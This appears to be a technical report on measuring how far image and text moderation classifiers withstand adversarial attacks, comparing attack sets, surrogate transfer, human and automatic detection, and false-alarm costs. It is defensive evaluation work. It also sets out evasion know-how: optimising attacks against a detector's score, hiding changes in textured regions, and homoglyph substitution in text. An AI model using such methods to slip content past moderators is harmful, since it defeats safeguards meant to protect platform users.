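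### What a finite attack set misses

Adding an attack to the set can shrink an input's smallest successful perturbation but never increase it. If smaller changes are never easier to notice and all successes are equally harmful, the estimated damage therefore never falls as the set grows. Any finite set then gives a lower bound on the damage that a better-equipped attacker with the same access could do. It may overstate the damage from a weaker attacker, such as when the set contains full-access attacks but the attacker can only submit pictures.

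For choosing between models, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is the same for all of them. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true probabilities of damage for two models, $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ the estimates, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the amounts by which the estimates fall short. Then

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2=(p_1-p_2)-(g_1-g_2)$$

If the two gaps are equal, they cancel out and the ranking is correct. If model 1 is more dangerous but its gap exceeds model 2's by more than $p_1-p_2$, the operator will pick the wrong model.

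Uesato and colleagues call the gap the model's obscurity to the attack, and found that it varied widely between models. They repeated the original tests of published defences, then ran attacks better suited to each one. Most of the defences made the parameters less useful to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. The stronger attacks either worked by trial and error or used the parameters of the whole system, including its defensive parts.

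| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original kind of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning pictures with a generative model (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% |
| Training on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% |
| Removing the perturbation with a second network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

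In the first round of tests, PixelDefend failed on 25% of pictures and the network trained on adversarial examples failed on 53%, so PixelDefend looked better by 28 percentage points. Under the stronger attack, it was worse by 37 points. For the adversarially trained network, only 0.2% of pictures withstood the original attack but not trial-and-error search. The original attack therefore probably missed few of that network's failures, though nobody could rule out a better attack.

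The problem extended beyond these 2017 defences. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be wrong, and blamed this largely on the difficulty of evaluating security. An operator who picks the model with the lowest estimated damage makes the problem worse, because an estimate can be low either because the model is safe or because the simulated attacks were poorly suited to it. New and unusual defences deserve the most suspicion because few people have tried to break them.

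Obscurity can still help against a limited attacker. Uesato and colleagues note that attacking PixelDefend takes a lot of computation, and someone with little computing power may have to give up. The operator can count on this only if the assumed attacker can't run the search and nobody else is likely to publish one that needs less computation.

### Measuring how much an attack finds

Since no one knows the true smallest perturbation for a large network, researchers compare attacks with one another. *AttackBench* (2024) introduced a measure for this, the Attack Optimality Index, and gave every attack the same maximum number of queries. A query is one pass through the network, forwards to get an answer or backwards to calculate how the answer depends on the pixels. *AttackBench* also found software faults in many attacks that kept them from finding smaller perturbations or from running at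 all. An operator's attack set can therefore be weak even if the methods are strong.

The index uses the attack success curve. For an attack $a$, let $S_a(\epsilon)$ be the share of inputs fooled with a change of at most $\epsilon$. Let $S_*(\epsilon)$ be the share fooled by the whole pool of attacks, taking the smallest success for each input, and let $S(0)$ be the share that the model gets wrong without an attack. In these terms,

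$$\text{AOI}(a)=\frac{\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}\big[S_a(\epsilon)-S(0)\big]\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}\big[S_*(\epsilon)-S(0)\big]\,d\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the size at which the pool has fooled the model on every input.

Suppose the pool fools a model on four pictures with changes of 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels, so $\epsilon_{\max}$ is 8. A single attack needs 2, 5 and 6 levels for the first three and fails on the last. The area under the pool's curve is (6 + 4 + 2 + 0)/4 = 3, and the area under the attack's is (6 + 3 + 2 + 0)/4 = 2.75. The attack's index is 2.75/3, or 92%. (This example is invented.)

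An attack that scores 100% does as well as the whole pool, but the pool may itself miss much smaller changes. The index also counts a miss of one level the same at every size. Misses affect expected damage most at the sizes where the detector's success changes fastest, so an attack with a slightly lower index could still give a better damage estimate.

### Dividing a budget of queries

Running every attack at full length takes a lot of computation, so Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, looked for a selection that takes less. They assembled seven minimum-norm attacks, each usable with one or more norms. They also ran versions that targeted each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and versions that started from five random points where the attack allowed it. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries per image.

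A greedy procedure then divides a fixed query budget among the attacks. It starts with no queries assigned, and at each step it considers adding queries to one attack, in multiples of 100. It chooses the addition that gives the largest increase per added query in the average index across a group of training models. It stops when the budget runs out or no addition raises the average. The procedure doesn't guarantee the best division, since there are too many possible divisions to check them all.

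Scionis and colleagues saved the selection of attacks at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture. Each tier extends the one before it, so an operator can start with the smallest and continue later. Under ℓ∞, the 4,000-query tier gives 800 queries to FMN and 3,200 to two versions of APGD-min. The 12,000-query tier includes a third attack, with 3,500 queries. Comparing four models on 1,000 pictures each at that tier takes up to 48 million queries (4 × 1,000 × 12,000).

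They built the selections on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their benchmark for comparison was AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that RobustBench, a public league table of robust models, uses for its rankings. Along with ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they tested the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. These are the index values for the 13 held-out models:

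| Norm | AutoAttack, lowest to highest | 12,000 queries, lowest to highest | Models on which the selection equals or beats AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 96.26% to 99.22% | 98.31% to 99.22% | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 93.67% to 99.99% | 98.42% to 99.95% | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 98.29% to 99.65% | 99.12% to 99.87% | 10 of 13 |

The narrower range is the most useful result for choosing between models. Under ℓ2, AutoAttack's index varies by more than six points from model to model, while the new selection's varies by about one and a half. Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average most under ℓ1, from 97.83% to 98.94%, and least under ℓ∞, from 99.29% to 99.57%.

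The comparison somewhat favours the new selections because their attacks come from the same pool that defines 100%. AutoAttack also tests one perturbation size at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at about ten sizes per model and join the results with straight lines, which may lower its index. At the single size that RobustBench uses for ℓ∞, AutoAttack succeeded more often than the 12,000-query selection on 8 of the 13 models, although the average difference was only 0.2 percentage points.

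All the attacks in the pool also use gradients, which are calculated from the model's parameters and show how each pixel affects its answer. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results unreliable for defences, such as PixelDefend and JPEG compression, that hide gradients or include steps that gradients can't be calculated through. An operator considering a model with such a defence should add trial-and-error attacks to the set, even when simulating an attacker with full access.

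The tiers can save time when one model is clearly worse. If, at every perturbation size, the new model does worse after 4,000 queries than the old one does after 12,000, more queries can only make the new model look worse. Scionis and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting it at once. This is safe as long as the old model's 12,000-query result is close to its true performance under attack. If the old model's gradients are masked, that result could be too favorable, and early rejection could discard the better model.

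### Uneven attacks and wrong rankings

AutoAttack's index under ℓ1, the share of the full pool's area it covers, is 93.61% on a CIFAR-10 model labelled C14 and 99.32% on another, C5. An operator who relied on AutoAttack would therefore underestimate C14's weakness by far more than C5's. With 12,000 queries, the new selection reaches 99.20% on C14 and 98.86% on C5, which makes the comparison between the models much fairer, though AutoAttack remains slightly stronger on C5. Scionis and colleagues built their selections using a group of models that includes both, so the selection's figures for C14 and C5 are not an independent test.

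The bias happens to do no harm in this pair, because C14 is so weak that both methods fool it on every picture at the standard perturbation size for AutoAttack tests under ℓ1. Between closer competitors, the order can change. At the same size, the models C7 and C19 withstood the two methods on these numbers of pictures, out of 1,000:

| | AutoAttack | 12,000-query selection | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
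| C7 | 111 | 117 | 111 |
| C19 | 113 | 104 | 104 |

C19 looks slightly safer under AutoAttack, but C7 looks safer under the new selection. Each figure is an upper limit on the number of pictures for which the model can withstand attack, so the lower figure for each model is the better estimate. These lower figures favour C7 by only seven pictures in a thousand, a difference that another sample could easily reverse. An operator with results from several attack sets should combine them picture by picture, keeping the smallest successful attack on each.

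### Attacks made on a substitute model

Attackers who can't read the target model's parameters or try images on it can still prepare adversarial examples on a stand-in model, usually called a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies this kind of attacker, who has full access to the surrogate and sends no queries to the target while preparing the attack.

To simulate this, the operator makes adversarial examples on surrogates and runs them on each candidate. The rule of keeping the smallest success needs to change, however, because these attackers can't see which of their attempts succeed. They have to settle on a size in advance. Suppose changes of 4 levels fool the target on 20% of pictures and go unnoticed 80% of the time, while changes of 16 levels fool it on 60%, including the same 20%, and go unnoticed 10% of the time. The probability of damage is 0.16 if the attacker always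 uses 4 levels and 0.06 with 16. Keeping the smallest success for each picture would give 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.20, an overestimate. (The figures are invented and the arithmetic comes from no source.)

A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that the target is safe. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that attacks through a surrogate are not guaranteed to succeed, and neither are other known black-box attacks. One of the ImageNet defences that Uesato and colleagues tested kept 75% accuracy against examples made on the same network without the defence, but 0% against an attacker with full access. With a better surrogate, an attacker could have reduced accuracy to anywhere between those two figures.

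The operator can't test every surrogate an attacker might build, so in 2025 Cox and Bunzel proposed choosing surrogates by their similarity to the target. They measure similarity with Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 calculated by feeding two networks the same inputs and comparing which inputs each network's layers treat as alike. Networks with a high score probably share many weaknesses, and a dissimilar surrogate may reveal others. Cox and Bunzel recommend using more than two surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one scoring about 0.55 or higher against the target and at least one scoring about 0.35 or lower. A regression, a formula fitted to past results, would then estimate the risk from the scores.

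Cox and Bunzel did not run an experiment or specify the regression. They rely on *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which covered 20 image networks and 14 attack variants, using every network as both surrogate and target. The similarity scores between the networks ranged from only 0.32 to 0.57, with a median of 0.45, so the suggested thresholds are close to the extremes. Many targets may have no surrogate that meets both thresholds.

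Klause and Bunzel trained a decision tree, a program that predicts by a series of yes-or-no questions, on 80% of the pairs of networks. It received their similarity and their numbers of layers, and had to predict how often attacks would transfer in the remaining pairs. The results varied greatly with the type of attack:

| Attacks | Predictions within 1 percentage point |
|---|---|
| Black-box, aimed at a chosen class | 96% |
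| Carlini-Wagner (a search for small changes), aimed at a chosen class | 91% |
| All attacks aimed at a chosen class | 8% |
| All attacks aimed at any wrong class | 4% |

For all attacks together, the tree's squared error was larger than if it had always predicted the average. Klause and Bunzel could not explain why it did so well on the first two groups, and ordinary correlations between similarity and transfer were inconsistent. One possible explanation is that the same networks appeared in the training and test pairs, so the tree could have identified them by their number of layers. It could not identify an operator's own model this way, because that model would not have been in the training pairs.

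Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the networks they were made for, but eight of the fourteen variants averaged 92% to 94% on other networks. Attacks normally work best on their original target, so these transfer rates may include errors that the attacks did not cause.

A surrogate's robustness may not be much help in choosing one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found that a surrogate's rank was not a significant factor in how well its adversarial examples transferred. *Defense That Attacks*, however, argues that robust models make better surrogates. Both could be right if it matters whether a surrogate has a defence but not how strong the defence is.

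Because the evidence is this thin, the operator should measure transfer directly instead of predicting it from similarity. The operator should attack every candidate using the same surrogates, some with defences and some without, and look at the success rate for each surrogate as well as the average. If one surrogate is far more successful than the others against a particular model, the average will understate the damage from an attacker who happens to choose that surrogate.

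## Estimating how often an attack goes unnoticed

Simulated attacks show how much each input must change before a model misclassifies it. To estimate damage, the operator also needs to know how often the moderator, or any other detector backing up the model, would miss a change of that size.

Klemenc and Trittenbach call the usual all-or-nothing size limit a "stark simplification", and say that in practice a suitable limit is hard to find and may not exist. Suppose moderators miss 90% of changes of 2 brightness levels and 50% of changes of 6. Attackers can fool filter 1 on every picture, but always need 6 levels. They can fool filter 2 on only half the pictures, with 2 levels. The probability of damage is 0.50 for filter 1 and 0.45 for filter 2, so there is little to choose between them. With a limit of 4 levels the figures would be 0 and 0.50, and with a limit of 8 they would be 1.00 and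 0.50. No limit gives figures close to the true ones. (The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic comes from no source.)

### The non-detection function

Klemenc and Trittenbach replace the limit with the non-detection function, the probability that a successful attack of a given perturbation size $\tau$ goes unnoticed:

$$\Psi(\tau)=P\big(\text{not noticed}\;\big|\;d_{\mathcal{A}}(x,M)=\tau\big)$$

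The size of a change alone can't predict whether someone will notice it in a particular picture, since faint grain is visible against a clear sky but disappears on gravel. The method only needs the average share of changes that people miss at each size, because the next step averages over many pictures. That average depends on the pictures used, so the pictures in the study should resemble the ones that attackers would alter.

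The operator could do without Ψ by showing the moderator every successful picture for every model and counting the misses. That estimate is sound, but the operator would have to repeat the work for each new model or attack. To get a curve instead, the operator

1. takes successful altered inputs of many sizes, from invisible to glaring, and mixes them with untouched ones,
2. shows them to the people who will do the job, under working conditions, and records which ones they miss,
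3. fits a falling curve to the results.

A common choice of curve is the logistic:

$$\Psi(\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b(\tau-m)}}$$

Here $m$ is the size at which reviewers miss half the changes, and $b > 0$ sets how steeply the curve falls. Klemenc and Trittenbach sketch such a fit on only 30 samples. They include the results of every attack, not just the smallest successful change for each picture, which gives a wider spread of sizes.

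Thirty samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With six pictures at each of five sizes, spread evenly around $m$ so that the true curve runs from 95% missed to 5%, the 95% confidence interval at the midpoint goes from 27% to 73%. The visibility curve in *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) rests on 1,500 judgments, from five observers who each judged 20 levels of distortion 15 times. With that many judgments the interval would shrink to between 46% and 54%. (Both intervals are this report's own arithmetic. They assume independent judgments, so five people judging repeatedly would give a somewhat wider one.)

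The plain logistic also falls all the way to zero, while tired moderators sometimes miss even a glaring change. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) handles a similar problem with an extra parameter that keeps the fitted probabilities away from 0 and 1. For moderators, two separate parameters make more sense:

$$\Psi(\tau)=l+\frac{1-l-f}{1+e^{\,b(\tau-m)}}$$

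where $l$ is the share they miss however large the change, and $f$ is roughly the share of untouched pictures that they flag. If $l$ is 5% and attackers can fool a model on every picture with very large changes, the probability of damage is 0.05. The plain curve would put it near zero.

### Misleading wording in the 2023 paper

Two phrases in the paper could mislead anyone who implements its method. Klemenc and Trittenbach call Ψ the "Detection Probability Function", but their formula defines it as the probability of *not* being detected. They also say that one can restrict Ψ to "monotonic non-decreasing functions", directly after explaining that larger changes are more likely to be caught. By their definition, Ψ should never increase as changes get larger. Their formulas are consistent with this, including the one for the pool-average detector, which they substitute for missing detection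 data.

Both mistakes can change which model the operator picks. In the North and South example, attackers fooled North on 60% of pictures and South on 30%, and the moderator caught 90% of the successful attacks on North and 10% of those on South. An operator who took the name literally would multiply by the chance of detection and get 0.54 for North and 0.03 for South, instead of 0.06 and 0.27, so South would wrongly look safer. An operator who required the fitted curve never to fall would get a flat line, because that is the closest such a curve can fit falling data. Every model would then have the same non-detection rate, and South would again look safer because attackers fooled it less often.

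### What people notice

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports the kind of trial an operator needs. In it, 330 people recruited online tried to spot altered photographs of birds. Each person judged 50 pictures, made up of ten photographs in five versions each, one unaltered and four with ℓ∞ changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacks targeted one of two standard networks, depending on the version of the survey.

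Participants almost always missed the smallest changes. They spotted most changes of 4 levels and more than 80% of changes of 8 levels. Many robustness benchmarks set their limit at 8 levels, so they count attacks as full successes even when untrained people would usually notice the changes. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness to very small changes matters more than robustness to larger ones.

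Moderators at work would probably miss more attacks than these participants, who knew they were looking for tampering and had seen examples of it. Four in five of the participants' pictures were altered, and they saw the same bird several times, so they could compare pictures. The detection rates also depend on how readily people said "altered", since someone who always said it would have caught every attack. Redgrave and Czajka give the exact rates, including the false alarms on untouched pictures, only in a chart.

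The human trial in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) is a better example of how to estimate how often people miss an attack. Fifty people judged whether two pictures were identical. The researchers estimated the rates of true and false detection in each session and corrected for bias. Every tenth trial showed two obviously different pictures, to check that people were paying attention. For the smallest changes, accuracy was 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

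Results from different trials are hard to combine. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared altered pictures with the originals side by side, on a scale from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (visible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for changes of up to 8 levels and rose above 2.5 at 16 and 32. Moderators don't have the original for comparison, and the scale rated how visible and annoying a change was, not whether it looked suspicious. An operator who uses a curve from such a study should at least check a few of its points with their own moderators.

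### One curve for every model

Klemenc and Trittenbach avoid most of the work by assuming that changes of equal size are equally visible, whichever model they are meant to fool. An operator then needs only one curve per application, such as copyrighted portraits or violent pictures, and can use it for every candidate model. The assumption depends on a distance measure that matches what people notice.

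How an attack looks can depend on how the network was trained. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) compared attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Large changes made to fool ordinary networks looked like noise, while those made to fool adversarially trained networks brought out features of another class, often making the image look like a picture of that class. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) found the same difference on CIFAR-10, though it was smaller for networks with milder protection.

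*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) measured how adversarial changes to images affect people. When the changes had an ℓ2 size of 30 and were made to fool an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Changes made to fool an ordinary network had very little effect on what people reported seeing.

These studies asked people what they saw in the picture, not whether somebody had tampered with it. Moderators will catch more attacks on the robust model than the shared curve predicts if the change looks odd, and may catch fewer if it looks natural. A violent picture that no longer looks violent to anyone doesn't count as a successful attack. Robust models also don't necessarily classify pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used images designed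 to make robust models disagree with one another. People mostly agreed on what these images showed, but individual models matched their answers mostly at chance level.

A wrong shared curve can reverse a ranking. Suppose attackers fool model 1 on 40% of pictures and model 2 on 30%, always with changes of 8 levels, and a shared curve puts Ψ(8) at 0.5. The probabilities of damage are 0.20 and 0.15, so model 2 looks safer. If moderators really miss 30% of the changes made against model 1 and 60% of those made against model 2, the figures are 0.12 and 0.18. (These numbers are invented too.)

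To test the assumption, the operator can record which model each altered picture was made for, then compare a single curve fitted to all the results with a separate curve for each model. Separate curves always fit at least as well, so the test is whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. With two models and the two-parameter logistic, it is if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 5.99, the usual 5% threshold. The test needs far more than 30 pictures. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 50% and 35% at a single size, the operator needs about 170 pictures per model (this report's own calculation). If that is too many, the operator can at least use separate curves for ordinary and adversarially trained models, where the evidence for a difference is strongest.

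### Automatic detectors

A program can check every altered input in the simulation, so the operator can count the attacks that get past both the model and the detector instead of fitting a curve. For some detectors, one curve couldn't cover several models anyway, because the detector's output depends on the internal workings of the classifier it protects.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind in *A Few Large Shifts*. A neural network processes a picture in layers, and they found that attacks tend to cause a sudden jump in the network's internal values at a few of these layers. One part of their detector tries to reconstruct the earlier layers from the last one and checks for large errors. The other part alters the picture slightly and checks whether the network's answer changes more than its internal values would suggest. As attacks grew larger, the first part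 generally detected them better, but the second often did worse. So for an automatic detector, Ψ may rise with the size of the attack, and the smallest successful change may not be the attacker's best choice.

It is tempting to test the classifier and the detector separately and multiply their failure rates. That is correct only if the two fail independently. Yun and colleagues checked this on three adversarially trained classifiers:

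| Classifier right under attack | Attacked inputs flagged | Both fail, assuming independence | Both fail, measured | Successful attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 25.97% | 22.56% | 75.8% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 31.66% | 25.43% | 70.9% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 11.90% | 16.92% | 61.7% |

The last three columns rearrange the published figures. The assumption made the two weaker classifiers look worse than they were, by 3.41 and 6.23 percentage points, and the most robust one look better, by 5.02 points. An operator who relied on it would have expected 11.9% of attacks on the most robust classifier to do damage, but 16.9% did, over two-fifths more. The ranking of the three classifiers stayed the same, but it could easily have changed if their results had been closer.

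The last column shows that the error comes from including attacks that failed to fool the classifier. With the most robust classifier, the detector flagged 73% of all attacked inputs but only 62% of those that fooled the classifier. Ψ is defined for successful attacks, so the operator should measure the detector on those alone.

### When the attacker optimises against the detector

All of this changes if attackers know the detector and can include it in their search. Yun and colleagues simulated such attackers by having them minimise

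$$-\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda\,s(x+\delta)\qquad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the picture, $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$, $s$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker puts on avoiding suspicion. They set the detector to flag 5% of untouched pictures and limited changes to 8 levels. An attack that ignored the detector got past an ordinary classifier and the detector less than 1% of the time. The attack that took the detector into account succeeded 77% to 79% of the time, depending on $\lambda$. Another detector-aware attack, which avoids having to choose $\lambda$, got through 66% of the time.

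The first detector-aware attack succeeded much less often, less than 7% of the time, when the classifier in front of the same detector was adversarially trained. Yun and colleagues counted only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the table above. They say stronger attacks of this type remain to be tried.

A curve over sizes is no use against such attackers, because size doesn't matter to them, so the operator has to run detector-aware attacks on each pair of classifier and detector. A human moderator has no score that attackers can calculate, but attackers can still hide their changes in grass or gravel, where people notice them less. If the assumed attacker would do this, the detection study should include pictures with such changes, or the fitted Ψ will be too low.

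### The cost of false alarms

A detector that flags every input misses no attacks. Ψ is then zero at every size, every model has a probability of damage of zero, and the moderator has to check every upload on the site. False alarms therefore need a cost of their own. In the formula for expected damage per input, this adds one term:

$$R=(1-\pi)\,(c_e\,e+c_f\,f)+\pi\,c_a\,p$$

Here $f$ is the share of untouched inputs that the detector flags, and $c_f$ is the cost of dealing with each false alarm. The other symbols mean the same as before.

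Yun and colleagues tested their detector at several settings against a simple one-step attack. When it flagged 1% of untouched pictures, 28.6% of attacks got past both the classifier and the detector. At false-alarm rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, that share fell to 8.5%, 2.7%, 1.4% and 0.6%. The table combines these results with invented costs of €0.50 per false alarm and €200 per unnoticed attack to give the cost of both per 1,000 uploads. It leaves out ordinary errors.

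| Untouched pictures flagged | Attack share 1% | Attack share 0.1% | Attack share 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €576 | €62 | €11 |
| 5% | €194 | €42 | €27 |
| 10% | €104 | €55 | €51 |
| 15% | €101 | €78 | €75 |
| 20% | €111 | €101 | €100 |
| 100% | €495 | €500 | €500 |

The best setting moves from 15% to 5% to 1% as attacks become rarer. Yun and colleagues instead choose the setting that maximises the system's guaranteed minimum accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. For an attack share of at most 1%, their rule gives the 1% setting. With the damage values assumed here and an attack share of 1%, that setting has the highest expected damage in the table, higher even than flagging everything.

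*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that provably catches all successful attacks up to a stated size, provided the operator has a valid bound on how fast the network's output can change. The detector rejects every picture for which the classifier's preferred class has only a slight lead over the next one. This works because a small change can't move a picture far past the boundary between two classes, so a small successful attack leaves the new class with only a slight lead. The detector also rejects every untouched picture with a slight lead.

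No usable bound is available for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate one for each picture, and their proof covers only some of the attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, their detector flagged 93.6% of untouched pictures when set to catch changes of ℓ2 size 0.5. Adversarial training cut this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. On a different network, with a limit of 0.1, the detector caught every attack they tried and flagged only 3.6% of untouched pictures. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on both the classifier and the detector, and the operator should measure it for every candidate model.

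A detector's false alarm rate can also change after installation. Yun and colleagues set their detector to flag 5% of clean pictures, then tested it on harmless variations. It flagged 78.8% of coarsely pixelated pictures and 35% of pictures with random noise, though changes in brightness and contrast made almost no difference. Resetting the threshold using pictures of the new kind brought all the rates back to around 5%. An upload site might need to reset its threshold in the same way if its users start sending heavily compressed photographs. Adjusting a detector to avoid false alarms usually makes it miss more attacks, as *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also found with medical scans. The operator therefore has to measure Ψ again after each adjustment.

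### Text

Klemenc and Trittenbach mention hate speech among the things an upload filter might look for, but their method fits text badly. Among one-character changes, no reader will see a Latin "a" replaced with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, many will notice a misspelling, and changing "now" to "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Ψ at a distance of one character could therefore be almost anything, depending mostly on which kind of change the attack makes.

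The probability of damage still means the same thing for text, and the operator can estimate it without a curve by showing reviewers the messages that fooled each model and counting how many they miss. With 100 messages per model, the estimated miss rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. If attackers can fool the model on 30% of messages, the probability of damage is uncertain by about 3 points (this report's arithmetic, ignoring the uncertainty in the 30%). The operator has to repeat the count for each new model, which is the work the curve was meant to avoid.

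The simulation also needs a new rule for choosing which message the attacker sends, because "the smallest change" no longer identifies the least suspicious one. Reviewers could judge several successful versions of each message. The simulation could then model a careful attacker by sending the version reviewers miss most often, or a careless one by sending a version at random.

Attacks that recolour or redraw parts of an image pose the same difficulty, since no norm limits them. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) replaces distance with human ratings. People rate how modified each picture looks, and an attack counts as imperceptible if its pictures' average rating is within 0.2 points of the average for real pictures from the same source. The protocol also includes checks that participants understand the task and are paying attention, and the required sample size is calculated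 in advance. Operators could rate messages in the same way. Comparison with real messages would matter at least as much as it does for pictures, because ordinary posts are full of misspellings.

In Fazlija and colleagues' trial with 346 people, all six attacks failed the test, although they were designed to look natural. The team also tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as a cheaper judge. It consistently flagged the pictures from only four of the attacks, so an operator who used it instead of human reviewers would have overestimated how often the other two go unnoticed.

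## Computing the probability of damage and its margin of error

For each model, the operator now has a list of the smallest successful perturbations. The operator also has a curve Ψ that gives the detector's chance of missing a perturbation of a given size. A model's probability of damage is the average of Ψ over its list, where an input counts as zero if no attack can fool the model on it.

### From simulation to a formula

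The most direct estimate uses a real reviewer, who sees the smallest successful change, if any, to each of $n$ inputs. The number of these changes that the reviewer misses, divided by $n$, estimates the probability of damage. Klemenc and Trittenbach's pseudocode for this procedure should clear the stored picture between inputs, but doesn't. As written, when no attack succeeds on an input, the code may score that input using the previous input's altered picture.

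With 1,000 pictures, this could take 1,000 verdicts for every model. To avoid them, the operator can replace each verdict with Ψ, the probability that the reviewer misses the change. If $d_i$ is the smallest successful perturbation for input $i$, the estimator becomes

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,d_i<\infty}\Psi(d_i)$$

Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that this replacement leaves the expected result unchanged. In their theorem, the true probability of damage is

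$$p=\int_0^\infty \Psi(\tau)\,dS(\tau)$$

where $S$ is the attack success curve, the share of inputs that attacks can fool with a change of at most $\tau$.

The proof groups the inputs by size. Among all inputs whose smallest successful perturbation is exactly $\tau$, the reviewer misses a share Ψ(τ), by the definition of Ψ. Some of those changes are easier to see than others, but only the share matters for the average. Adding up the groups, each weighted by how common it is, gives the integral. Inputs that no attack can fool belong to none of the groups and contribute nothing. In a sample, the curve $S$ jumps by $1/n$ at each perturbation found, which turns the integral into the sum above. (In the preprint, the integrals contain a superfluous $d\tau$, and the sums divide by the symbol for the whole data space where the sample size belongs.)

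The probability of damage is the sum divided by the number of all inputs, $n$, not just the fooled ones. If attacks fool a model on two of four pictures and the reviewer misses each of those changes 90% of the time, the probability of damage is (0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.45. Dividing by two would give 0.90, the chance that the reviewer misses an attack that has already fooled the model.

### Two models and two reviewers

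Suppose the operator tests models A and B on the same four pictures. The smallest successful perturbations, in brightness levels out of 255, are 2, 4, 5 and 6 for A and 1, 3, 7 and 8 for B. Let Ψ be the logistic curve with slope $b$ = 1:

$$\Psi(\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\tau-m}}$$

A watchful reviewer misses half the changes at $m$ = 2 levels, and a lax one at $m$ = 6. (The numbers are invented, and the calculations with these two models, here and below, come from no source.)

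| | Ψ for the four pictures | Probability of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, watchful reviewer | 0.500, 0.119, 0.047, 0.018 | 0.17 |
| Model B, watchful reviewer | 0.731, 0.269, 0.007, 0.002 | 0.25 |
| Model A, lax reviewer | 0.982, 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 | 0.77 |
| Model B, lax reviewer | 0.993, 0.953, 0.269, 0.119 | 0.58 |

Model A is safer with the watchful reviewer, and B with the lax one. The watchful reviewer catches nearly every change above 4 levels, so the damage comes mostly from the two pictures that need the smallest changes, and these need less on B (1 and 3 levels) than on A (2 and 4). The lax reviewer misses those changes on both models, so the ranking depends on the pictures that need larger changes, and these need more on B. The ranking changes at about $m$ = 3.9. An operator who knows that $m$, the size at which the reviewer misses half of all changes, is below 3 levels can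 choose A without measuring it more closely.

### Fixed limits and areas as special cases

Several familiar measures of robustness use the same formula with a different Ψ. If the reviewer misses every change up to a limit $\epsilon$ and catches every larger one, Ψ is a step function, and its average is the share of inputs for which an attack within the limit can fool the classifier. This share is the attack success rate, or one minus robust accuracy.

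| Limit, in levels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Whether A or B looks better depends on the limit, and at some limits they tie. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results for only one limit. It recommends comparing whole curves instead.

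The area under the robust-accuracy curve summarises such a curve in one number. It corresponds to a reviewer whose chance of missing a change falls in a straight line, from 1 at size zero to 0 at some size $T$. For a perturbation $d$ below $T$, Ψ is then $(T-d)/T$. The distance $T-d$ is the length of the stretch, between 0 and $T$, over which attacks can fool that input. Averaged over all inputs, these stretches add up to the area under the attack success curve:

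$$p=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(\tau)\,d\tau = 1-\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \rho(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here $\rho = 1 - S$ is robust accuracy. The probability of damage is therefore one minus the ratio of the area to the size limit. With this reviewer, ranking models by area is the same as ranking them by probability of damage.

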